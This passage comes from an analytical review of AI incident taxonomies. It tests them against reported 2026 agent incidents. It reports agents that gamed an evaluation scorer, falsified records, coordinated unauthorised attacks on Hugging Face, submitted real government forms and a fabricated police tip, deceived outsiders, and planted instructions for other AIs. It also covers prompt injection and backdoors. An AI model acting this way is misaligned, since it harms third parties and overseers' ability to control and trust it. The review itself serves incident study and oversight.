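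The categories changed from an earlier version of the paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, which had 18 failure modes in four categories. To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, close to the figure for Microsoft's cloud incidents. This kappa applies only to those 15 traces, not to the labels in the full dataset, which has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks. The researchers also built a language-model judge to apply the categories automatically.

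One failure mode that arises between agents is "information withholding", which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists when it applies MAST to its own traces. Suppose the firm had used two agents, one to find the right page and one to fill in the form. The first notices that the address has changed to the city's real website but doesn't mention it, and the second completes the form it receives. The withholding doesn't have to be intentional. Another mode in the same category, "reasoning-action mismatch", can occur with only one agent, when its actions contradict its stated reasoning.

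MAST defines a failure as not achieving the task's intended objectives, which leaves out some emergent failures. If the agents completed the form on the copy and then also submitted the real one, they would have achieved their objective, and the run could count as a success. A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), has a similar limit because it is based on runs that ended in a wrong answer. It does allow several labels for one failure, because the causes can interact.

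*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a failure that no single MAST mode matched cleanly. Agents estimating probabilities anchored on a midpoint because they were seeking consensus. The researchers assigned the case to the nearest mode, 2.4, which they described as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists 2.4 as "information withholding", so adding up the 2.4 cases from both papers would combine two different failures.

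### Causes and the evidence for them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from a single incident and look for its causes. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to working conditions, supervision and the organisation. Their framework has three types of factor:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
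- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that people can observe in an agent's outputs or behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. These flaws include doing an undesirable task competently, so the framework could cover the agents that completed both forms.

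Each type of factor needs different evidence. The table gives possible factors in the stray form:

| Type | Possible factor | Evidence that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding did not check addresses before opening them | System documentation, change logs and scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | The copy contained a live link, and the prompt did not rule out the real site | The tester's prompt, the pages the agent read and details of its browser |
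| Cognitive | The agent treated the real website as part of the test | The model's reasoning traces, outputs and actions |

Reasoning traces and records of actions can help with all three types. If the firm's agent wrote that the address had changed and then carried on, it probably misunderstood what the change meant. If the address never appears in the trace, the agent more likely failed to observe the change. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its action.

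In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues could infer from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter a malicious email. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Answering that would require reasoning traces, which Microsoft had not published.

The framework suits emergent failures because it doesn't require a single root cause. After updating GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI found that the model had become excessively flattering. The company thought the cause may have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. An investigator can record all the changes as system factors without calling any of them defective. Ezell and colleagues also let investigators classify the same factor as both systemic and contextual if that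 helps someone find a remedy.

The main obstacle is getting the evidence. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. If the city had to wait 84 days for an explanation, as Australia reportedly did, a supplier with that policy might already have deleted the logs.

### A psychiatric manual for machines

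*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) classifies AI behaviour the way a psychiatric manual classifies disorders. It describes 32 dysfunctions in seven groups, from failures of knowledge to corrupted values. Its term for hallucination is "synthetic confabulation". An AI with "goal-genesis delirium" invents and pursues objectives that nobody requested.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* classifies AI failures by analogy with human psychopathology. It draws on failures already known to researchers and on recurring patterns in publicly documented cases. It uses psychiatry rather than engineering models such as fault trees because psychiatry deals with persistent patterns of behaviour in a complex, adaptive system. It aims to describe "emergent, behavioral syndromes", so it addresses emergent failure more directly than the Microsoft and OWASP catalogues do.

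Each dysfunction must be a persistent pattern, so the stray form would count as one only if the agent kept making the same kind of mistake. Even then, the closest entry may be "transliminal simulation leakage", in which an AI mistakes fiction for reality. The firm's agent did roughly the reverse by treating a real website as part of a test.

One objection is that these labels name a behaviour without explaining it. Suppose a firm asks why its agent keeps inventing tasks for itself, and a consultant diagnoses goal-genesis delirium. If the only evidence for the diagnosis is the behaviour itself, the firm still doesn't know the cause.

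Watson and Hessami reply that the framework is "analogical, not literal" and describes the "what" of a dysfunction, leaving the "how" and "why" to other research. A description can be useful on its own, as Mogul's classes of emergent misbehaviour are. People who monitor an agent need to know which behaviour to look for.

This defence works less well for some of their other claims. They include a dysfunction only if it has a plausible cause specific to AI, and they suggest that the syndromes may correspond to failures inside the model. These are claims about mechanism, which need a different kind of evidence. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that anyone who claims to find psychopathology in an AI must identify the relevant computations in its internal processing. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) calls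 for experiments that can distinguish the proposed process from alternatives. Both arguments show that much work remains before a diagnosis could count as an explanation, though neither refutes its use as an analogy.

Classifying by symptoms also groups failures that other schemes separate. Watson and Hessami write that a Trojan attack, which gives a model a backdoor, might appear as "personality inversion". A model that develops a contrary persona without an attacker would get the same diagnosis. The US definition of a control incident, however, excludes actions that a backdoor caused.

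### Cases that do not fit

The schemes differ in their sources and in what an annotator can do with a failure that matches none of their entries.

| Scheme | Main source | What happens to a case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Expert judgement and red-team tests | It waits for a new version |
| OWASP's list, as used in AIR | Expert judgement | AIR marks it out of scope if it involves the wrong kind of system |
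| AIR's own fields | Publicly disclosed events | It can go under "other" or "unknown" |
| MAST | Execution traces | Users choose the nearest mode or several modes |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | Accident research and published AI cases | The investigator can add a factor |
| *Psychopathia Machinalis* | Research literature, documented cases and analogy | An isolated failure stays out, and a recurring one needs a new entry |

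The main advantage of a catalogue is that experts can list a failure before it happens, but they tend to find the failures they expect. Traces of agent runs show behaviour in detail, though only on tasks that researchers chose. Disclosed incidents show what went wrong in real use, usually without the logs that would explain it.

Ezell and colleagues' approach is the quickest for the first failure of its kind, because an investigator can name a new factor immediately. As with GMF's open labels, though, two investigators may give the same factor different names. Users of Microsoft's taxonomy share a vocabulary but had to wait 14 months for its second version. Until then, a team that found a new kind of failure could only use the nearest entry, and later readers wouldn't know that the label fit poorly.

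AIR's "other" category at least keeps such records visible. Some of its 113 records may have vague sources. An analyst could read them all and check whether any describe incidents that started in the same way, and whether the seven named categories in that field fail to cover it.

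## How would each scheme classify the incidents of 2026?

The stray form example is hypothetical, but several real agents behaved in much the same way in 2026. Three of the best-documented events began in tests. The organisations involved labelled them differently, and some changed their labels as they learned more.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators came from the research organisations METR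 and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how the automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the search was pointless because the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to fool.

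The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the Hugging Face breach a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August it was describing the agents' actions as "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks, and the event as a "warning shot". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) uses a third label in its title. A failed response may explain why the attack lasted as long as it did, but not why it began.

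Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an "AI-driven intrusion". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did not know at the time whose agent was responsible and had reported the intrusion to the police. After OpenAI came forward five days later, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". An annotator who labelled the event on 17 July could reasonably have called it an intentional attack, but would have had to correct the label the following week.

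The AI Incident Database lists the intrusion as Incident 1604. According to its summary, the models allegedly accessed test solutions, which suggests they were stealing answers. Wijk and colleagues think the more important motive was learning how to trick the scorer. An annotator working only from the summary might therefore record answer theft and miss this motive.

The OECD's monitor has three records of largely the same event: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*. The monitor probably split the event because news coverage continued for weeks. Two of the machine-written explanations call it a malfunction, but OpenAI's own account makes sense without that label, since the agents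 were pursuing a high score much as their training had encouraged them to.

### The visa forms

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department received 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. All were incomplete, so the department processed none.

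This is very close to the stray form. A broken practice copy probably caused all 20 applications, but this is an inference. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not name the agency in its example of the practice form, and that the visa figures came separately from the State Department.

Anthropic classed such events as "unintended" behaviour and called them "lower-severity cases". It listed four types, including submitting forms the model should not have submitted, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The White House described the same group of incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

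"Fraudulent" usually implies an intention to deceive, so an annotator who took the word literally could classify the visa forms as scams. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted the department to receive a false application. Both labels also come from parties with an interest in how serious the event sounds, so an annotator would do better to classify the facts than to copy either label.

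### The UK AISI runs

UK AISI set its cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and tested seven models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Besides the attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, agents sent messages to real people, planted instructions for other AI systems to find, and offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge.

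The people affected included the project's maintainer, who refused the code, and other users of GitHub, which hosts the project. UK AISI declared a "security incident" and describes the agents' behaviour as "unsanctioned". It says its investigations have found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The AI Incident Database covers all of this in a single entry, Incident 1633. UK AISI likewise says that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents", because most came from one sustained line of activity. The same events would count as 10 if tallied by run and 19 if tallied by action.

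### Two contrasting cases

A prompt injection can produce a similar result for a different reason. Suppose a customer asks a commercial agent to pay a bill. A fraudster has hidden text giving another account number on the web page, and the agent sends the payment there. The customer loses the money, and a security team would call the event an attack.

UK AISI's runs show how a control incident could lead to a prompt injection. If another organisation's coding assistant had obeyed one of the planted instructions, it would have been the victim of a prompt injection. But no person would have ordered the attack, because the agent planted the text without being told to. The assistant's operator would record an adversarial source, while UK AISI would record a control incident.

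In the other contrasting case, companies' pricing algorithms raised fuel prices for drivers in Germany by responding to one another, although nobody had explicitly coordinated them, according to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026). There was no attack, and each algorithm did its assigned task of setting prices. Fernández Ashman and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion and describe the resulting incidents as "emergent" because they come from the interaction between systems, not from a failure in one of them.

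### The five cases under five schemes

Every classification in the table is an interpretation of the scheme's definitions, not a label that a database or regulator has published. The AI Incident Database itself decided to list the Hugging Face intrusion and the UK AISI runs as incidents.

| Case | GMF | MIT causal taxonomy | US control incident | California's SB 53 | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
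| Hugging Face intrusion | "Unsafe Exposure or Access", and a new label for reward hacking | AI, unintentional, pre-deployment | Yes | Arguable, under the deception clause | Doubtful |
| Visa forms | "Unsafe Exposure or Access" and "Generalization Failure" | AI, unintentional, pre-deployment | Probably | No | No |
| UK AISI runs | "Unsafe Exposure or Access", and a new label for deceiving outsiders | AI, unintentional, pre-deployment | Yes | No | No |
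| Prompt injection | A new label for planted instructions | Human, intentional, post-deployment | No | No | Only if the loss is serious |
| Pricing algorithms | A new label for interaction | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Probably not | No | Doubtful |

The MIT causal taxonomy gives the three test incidents identical labels, and the pricing case differs from them only in timing. The label "unintentional" is disputable for the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway, so the attack was an expected result of the goal they were pursuing. It is unintentional only if the annotator judges by OpenAI's goal, which seems to be the approach in the AI Incident Database's examples.

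The US definition is easier to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion as a whole than to each agent, because many of the agents acted on requests from other agents. In a random sample of 30, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries. If that coordinator counted as an adversarial source, the actions of agents following its instructions would fall outside the definition. An investigator can avoid this odd result by treating the whole group as the source of one incident.

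Pricing algorithms may not meet an earlier part of the definition. Agent systems "typically consist of at least one generative SI model" and the software around it, according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). A program that sets fuel prices may not contain a generative model.

The Hugging Face incident might fall under California's law even though it injured no one. The law's deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and that falsifying a few entries does not demonstrate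 a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could answer that the developer relied on those transcripts to learn what its agents had done.

The Hugging Face case may not meet the EU definition, mainly because it may not be severe enough. The known effects were unauthorised access and the loss of limited private data, so the event would qualify only if these effects amounted to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The pricing case could involve large losses spread over many drivers, but it doesn't fit the draft guidelines' assumption that a single system is involved.

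### A faulty test or an emergent failure?

All three tests had set-up defects. OpenAI's evaluation contained impossible tasks, and Anthropic's practice form did not load. In a number of UK AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Anyone who thinks these defects are enough to explain the events will classify them as operational errors. Otherwise, they are emergent failures to which an operational error contributed.

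One way to decide is to check whether the behaviour also occurs without the defect. UK AISI could check this because some of its prompts were sound. It reports that in some runs the agent acted the same way even when it had the instructions it needed, and concludes that the faulty prompt "does not fully explain the behaviours".

The differences between models point the same way. The figures in this table follow from UK AISI's totals:

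| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the evaluation, so access alone can't account for a difference this large. The comparison is still rough, because the faulty prompts may not have been evenly distributed among the models. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. UK AISI acknowledges that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

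OpenAI's figures are a reason to give the defect more weight. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented most of the activity.

That would have removed the situation that prompted the behaviour more than its source. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. A model with these tendencies will also be given impossible tasks outside a test, since customers often ask for things that can't be done. The Hugging Face intrusion is therefore better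 described as an emergent failure, with the impossible tasks as its trigger, roughly as Orthogonal Defect Classification uses the word.

Anthropic's other incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were wrongly described to them as an offline simulation. The Decoder reports that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. On those facts, the wrong instructions explain nearly all of Claude's behaviour, as they would a person's.

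But The Decoder also reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic identified two "alignment issues" that recurred across the incidents: a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The wrong instructions explain why a model would begin such an attack, but not why it would continue after the evidence contradicted them. An investigator may need to classify each run separately, depending on what the model had seen when it acted.

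The visa forms fall in between. The page's failure to load explains why the model didn't complete the practice form, but it was no reason to submit a real one, since the model could have reported the problem instead. "Emergent" is the more likely classification, though it would be more certain if Anthropic published how often the model stopped when a practice page failed.

This question matters more in some schemes than in others. An annotator using GMF can record both the faulty set-up and the model's behaviour. In the MIT taxonomy, the answer could change the entity from "AI" to "human", and a search for failures caused by AI would then miss the event. The US label stays the same either way, since a control incident can involve an agent exploiting someone's mistake. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit such weaknesses frequently. Because the label covers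 both cases, a count of US control incidents would combine events that better test procedures could have prevented with events that would have happened anyway.

### Events without proven harm

The schemes differ even more on the UK AISI runs than the table shows. The AI Incident Database accepted the runs as an incident, which its rule for near harm supports because the maintainer who refused the malicious code was independent of UK AISI's system. Under the OECD's definitions they would be a hazard, since nobody has shown that harm occurred. Eurasia Review's piece treats them as a near miss, but under the US definition they are a full control incident. The Californian and European laws would require no report.

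"No proven harm" is also a weaker claim than "no harm". UK AISI reports that some of the actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. A member of the public opened a file in an isolated environment because they suspected that the code was malicious. GitHub helped remove what the agent had left behind, and the maintainer spent time dealing with people who did not exist. Few schemes make clear whether wasted time or being lied to counts as harm. If it does, the runs were harmful from the start, and the remaining dispute is about severity.

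The visa forms are a borderline case for the AI Incident Database. The State Department's practice of not processing incomplete applications was independent of Anthropic's model, and this supports classifying the forms as near harm. But the applications were incomplete because of how the model had filled them in, and it isn't obvious that any of them came close to harming anyone. An editor could reasonably enter them as an issue instead.

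A false tip that another Claude model sent to the police in Philadelphia is a clearer example of near harm. The model found a web page asking for information about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented claim to have seen someone who matched a description. The site's spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it, PJ Media reports. Anthropic said the model appeared to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. Whatever the model's intent, investigators could have wasted time on the tip or turned their attention to an innocent person if it had reached them.

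There are good reasons to limit the legal duty to report to events that cause harm, though they don't show that harmless events are uninformative. Developers run many tests, and an agency that received a notice for every stray form might overlook serious incidents. Hoefer adds that candid reports can expose a company to lawsuits and prosecution, which gives it a reason to report as little as it can.

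When a scheme has a harm threshold, luck partly determines which emergent failures it records. UK AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow, resting on human vigilance". A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code, and the same behaviour would then have entered the records that require harm. Of the three test incidents, only the Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets a harm threshold today, while all three probably count as control incidents.

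Harm is easier to show in the pricing case than in the visa case because drivers paid more, but no agent crossed a boundary and nobody can identify when the incident occurred. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the EU's guidelines to cover harm that accumulates over many occurrences, and to let outsiders such as researchers report it. An outsider could notice that prices had risen across a whole market, which no company would see by checking whether its own algorithm worked.

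## How well do the taxonomies capture novel failures?

A taxonomy can miss a new kind of failure in three ways. Two people may label the same report differently, the categories may have no good place for the failure, or the event may never reach the archive. Researchers have some evidence on all three, but most of it comes from familiar failures, because new ones are rare in the records labelled so far.

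### Agreement on a rare label

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 incident reports, and each decides which of them describe an emergent failure.

| | B: emergent | B: not emergent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: emergent** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **A: not emergent** | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| **Total** | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 92 incidents. That sounds good, but both of them reject nearly everything, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each annotator calls 8% of the incidents emergent, so by chance both would choose "emergent" 0.64% of the time (0.08 × 0.08) and both would reject it 84.64% of the time (0.92 × 0.92). Together that makes 85.28%. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

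κ = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.46

On a widely used scale, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement. A third person who rejected all 100 incidents without reading them would also agree with either annotator 92% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

The same number of disagreements lowers kappa less when the label is common. If both annotators had called 46 incidents emergent, both had rejected 46, and they had split on the other eight as before, kappa would be 0.84. A single kappa for a whole taxonomy can therefore be high because annotators agree about the common categories, even if they agree poorly about a rare one.

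A published total can also hide disagreement between annotators. Each annotator found eight emergent failures, but they agreed on only four of the 12 incidents that at least one of them called emergent.

Small samples make these problems worse. If each annotator had accepted one more of the other's cases, kappa would have risen from 0.46 to 0.63, which counts as "substantial" on the same scale. At this rate, each annotator would have to read roughly 625 reports to find about 50 emergent failures, and none of the agreement checks described below used nearly that many reports.

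### How often human labellers agree

Two annotators independently classified every incident under the CSET taxonomy. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describes the procedure but doesn't report how often they agreed. Paeth and colleagues don't give a figure either, but they report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET's annotators without removing it, partly because each annotator brings different cultural and personal experience. The AI Incident Database hosts individual annotators' labels as separate taxonomies, so an outsider could probably use them to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement. The result would be only indirectly relevant to emergent failures, since the second edition of the taxonomy has no field for them.

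MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a very small pilot of how consistently people apply the MIT taxonomies. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents from the AIID, using only the raw reports and the same instructions as the language model that normally classifies incidents. The team measured agreement on ordered ratings with a weighted kappa, which treats 1 against 4 as a much worse disagreement than 2 against 3. Kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act.

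Severity is difficult to rate partly because reports are incomplete. If a newspaper wrote that the stray form had cost a claimant "a payment", one reviewer might assume the payment would have covered a week's groceries and another a month's rent.

People can disagree even on narrow questions about physical harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked raters whether incidents matched a question about injuries involving autonomous vehicles, and agreement between pairs of human raters averaged a kappa of 0.56. Each topic had only three to six such pairs, and the researchers call the exercise a sanity check.

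Causes seem harder to agree on than harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150 using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for missing labels. Agreement was acceptable for categories of harm but only moderate for failure modes. The comparison is fairly sound because both kinds of label were applied to the same incidents, although the two lists of categories may have differed in quality.

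The study also shows why a random sample reveals little about rare categories. One of its harm categories, human rights and civil liberties, had two incidents in the full dataset. A random sample of 150 would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one, so overall agreement could be excellent even if nobody had tested that category.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing incidents from every category. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta labelled 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels, and the two agreed on every one. The incidents covered all five of the taxonomy's classes that have real examples. But two people who disagreed about one incident in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time. Choosing incidents this way also makes rare classes artificially common, so the result doesn't show how well the labels would work on an ordinary stream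 of reports, where most incidents fall outside those classes.

Annotators agree most when they have detailed records of what the system did. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four root causes, such as infrastructure and model configuration. When the researchers had 31 of the 156 incidents labelled again, kappa was 0.89. That is close to the figures for Microsoft's cloud incidents and the multi-agent taxonomy MAST, where annotators also had internal records or full traces. These studies had other advantages, including labelling rules that the teams had refined on similar cases, but the results suggest that an annotator's access to evidence may matter as much as the wording of the categories. Two engineers with the stray agent's logs could probably agree on whether anyone had told it to use the real website, while two people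 who had only read news reports might have to guess.

### Language models as labellers

A language model assigns the cause labels for most incidents in the AIID. In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The differences were more common for qualitative harms, such as those to democratic norms, than for harms that can be counted. The MIT AI Risk Repository now reports that the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article with the details is forthcoming.

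The June 2026 pilot gives some support to this claim. The team compared eight models' labels with those its two reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or exceeded the human baseline for severity, domain and the causal fields without changes to their instructions. The models did badly on the EU risk levels at first, with four of the eight scoring worse than chance. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where they disagreed with the reviewers, and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

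There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. The team refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents it used to report success, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new reports. It plans to test this on a held-out set of human-reviewed incidents. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures them against the answer reviewers agreed on after discussion, while the human baseline compares two reviewers' answers before discussion. Discussion should remove some individual mistakes, which would make the agreed answer easier to match than one reviewer's first attempt.

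The baseline for severity was also low. Haiku 4.5 exceeded it by one of the widest margins, but when the team ran the model three times on the same incident, it repeated its own answer only 69% of the time across the five taxonomies. Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time, although a model can also repeat a wrong answer.

For emergent failures, the causal fields matter most, and MIT AI Incident Tracker found these the easiest for models. But the team measured performance by the percentage of exact matches, with no correction for chance. In the AI Incident Database's existing labels, 958 of 988 incidents are "post-deployment", so a model that always gave that answer would be right 97% of the time. If it answered "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" for every incident, it would match about three-quarters of all the causal labels. The pilot had a different mix of incidents, so these percentages don't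 apply to it directly, but a model can get many exact matches without distinguishing between incidents.

The pilot also provides almost no evidence about subdomain 7.1, which covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with people's. By design, the sample had two incidents from the seventh domain, where nearly all of the AIID's labels are 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. Two incidents drawn at random from that domain would both have been 7.3 about 94% of the time. A useful validation of the 7.1 label would need dozens of incidents that experts had placed there or seriously considered placing there, which is more than the AIID has.

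### How much of the archive has labels

A taxonomy can't reveal a new pattern in incidents that nobody has labelled. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID in 2024, at most 29% of its incidents had CSET labels and at most 25% had GMF labels. CSET's own count is somewhat higher, at nearly 300 labelled incidents by June 2024, when it stopped annotating.

| Taxonomy | AIID incidents with labels | Labels that record doubt or a poor fit |
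|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | 100 | Severity "unclear/unknown" for 16 |
| CSET, second edition | 214 in 2024 | Sector "other" for 3 and "unclear" for 1 |
| GMF | 188 in 2024 | "Potential" marks a cause that is probable but not established |
| MIT, on the AIID's website | 988 | "Other" for 8 by entity, 8 by timing and 12 by intent |

According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody had applied any of these taxonomies to the full database as of July 2026. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* gives a larger total for the MIT taxonomies, 1,600 incidents. The UK AISI runs are Incident 1633, so if the AIID numbers its incidents consecutively, 1,600 must be most of the archive.

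The MIT taxonomy has an "other" option only in the fields that record who acted, whether the outcome was intended and when it happened. The domain and subdomain fields, where a new kind of failure should show up, have none. A labeller has to choose a listed subdomain even if none fits, so a broad one such as 7.3 may include incidents that belong in a category the taxonomy lacks. Although the residual classes are tiny, the categories may therefore not fit nearly everything.

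A "none of these" label would help, but it needs a careful definition. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 entries or marked them out of scope. The out-of-scope label is for real harms that are not vulnerabilities in a language model, such as a biased hiring tool or a surveillance drone. Neither is a new kind of failure, so an increase in out-of-scope incidents would mostly show that the collection had become more varied. The Agent Incident Registry's out-of-scope records have the same limitation.

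Disagreement among the three models may be a better sign of a poor fit. The researchers recorded which incidents had a strong consensus and which remained unresolved. An editor looking for new failures could start with the unresolved ones, though many of them may just be badly reported. The researchers found that their measurements were weaker for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, a public archive of AI controversies whose summaries read like journalism. Agreement isn't proof of a good fit either, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

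MIT AI Incident Tracker suggests that future work could score how relevant each category is to an incident instead of choosing one. The stray form might score 6 out of 10 for category 7.1 and 7 for category 7.3. An incident that scored below 3 in every category would deserve a closer look, but the current method gives it the same kind of label as an incident that fits a category perfectly.

### What researchers had to add

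Researchers who apply an existing taxonomy to new incidents often have to extend it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC in which they considered a generative AI system to be at fault. They started with two published taxonomies of harm and other researchers' taxonomy of AI failures, which was based on 283 earlier incidents, and revised all three as they read.

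Li and colleagues needed to make only modest changes to the harms in earlier taxonomies. Those taxonomies had treated privacy violations as a single harm, so they made privacy and security a separate category and filled it from an existing list of privacy risks. Only one of their 41 harms, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the literature they had reviewed. Their example is a flood of low-quality AI-written stories that led several magazines to close their online submissions.

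The failure modes changed much more. The older taxonomy dealt with engineering failures, but in many of the 499 incidents the system worked and a person misused it. Li and colleagues therefore added modes for how people use AI, and one of these, malicious use, became the most common, with 198 incidents. They also divided the older "implementation failures" into hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning and failure to comply with contextual norms. The revised taxonomy had 14 failure modes, and each incident could be assigned all that applied.

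This is good evidence that a list of failures can go out of date within a few years. The incidents also changed a lot. An earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds found that most harmed the person using the system and that most were not malicious. In Li and colleagues' set, most of the people harmed had not used the system, a difference they attribute to generative AI.

The older taxonomy's main gap was misuse, which it had never tried to cover and which is not emergent failure. None of the 14 new modes specifically covers an agent that acts outside its task. The stray form might fit under "failure to comply with contextual norms", which covers systems that fail to meet users' expectations and lists gibberish as an example. It might also fit under "unanticipated use", which covers cases where a developer overlooks a plausible use of the system. The list would probably need another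 revision to cover the incidents of 2026.

The study also did not test whether its own list would work on later incidents. Li and colleagues adjusted the categories until they fitted these 499 incidents, and then counted the same incidents. After training, two of them coded the incidents independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. This probably improved the labels, but someone who had missed those discussions might apply the categories differently.

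Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, worked on a larger scale but asked a different question. They collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used a language model to extract what people had done in response, which 6,893 of the articles described. They compared these responses with MIT's taxonomy of risk mitigations, which other researchers had built from 13 published frameworks, and added four categories:

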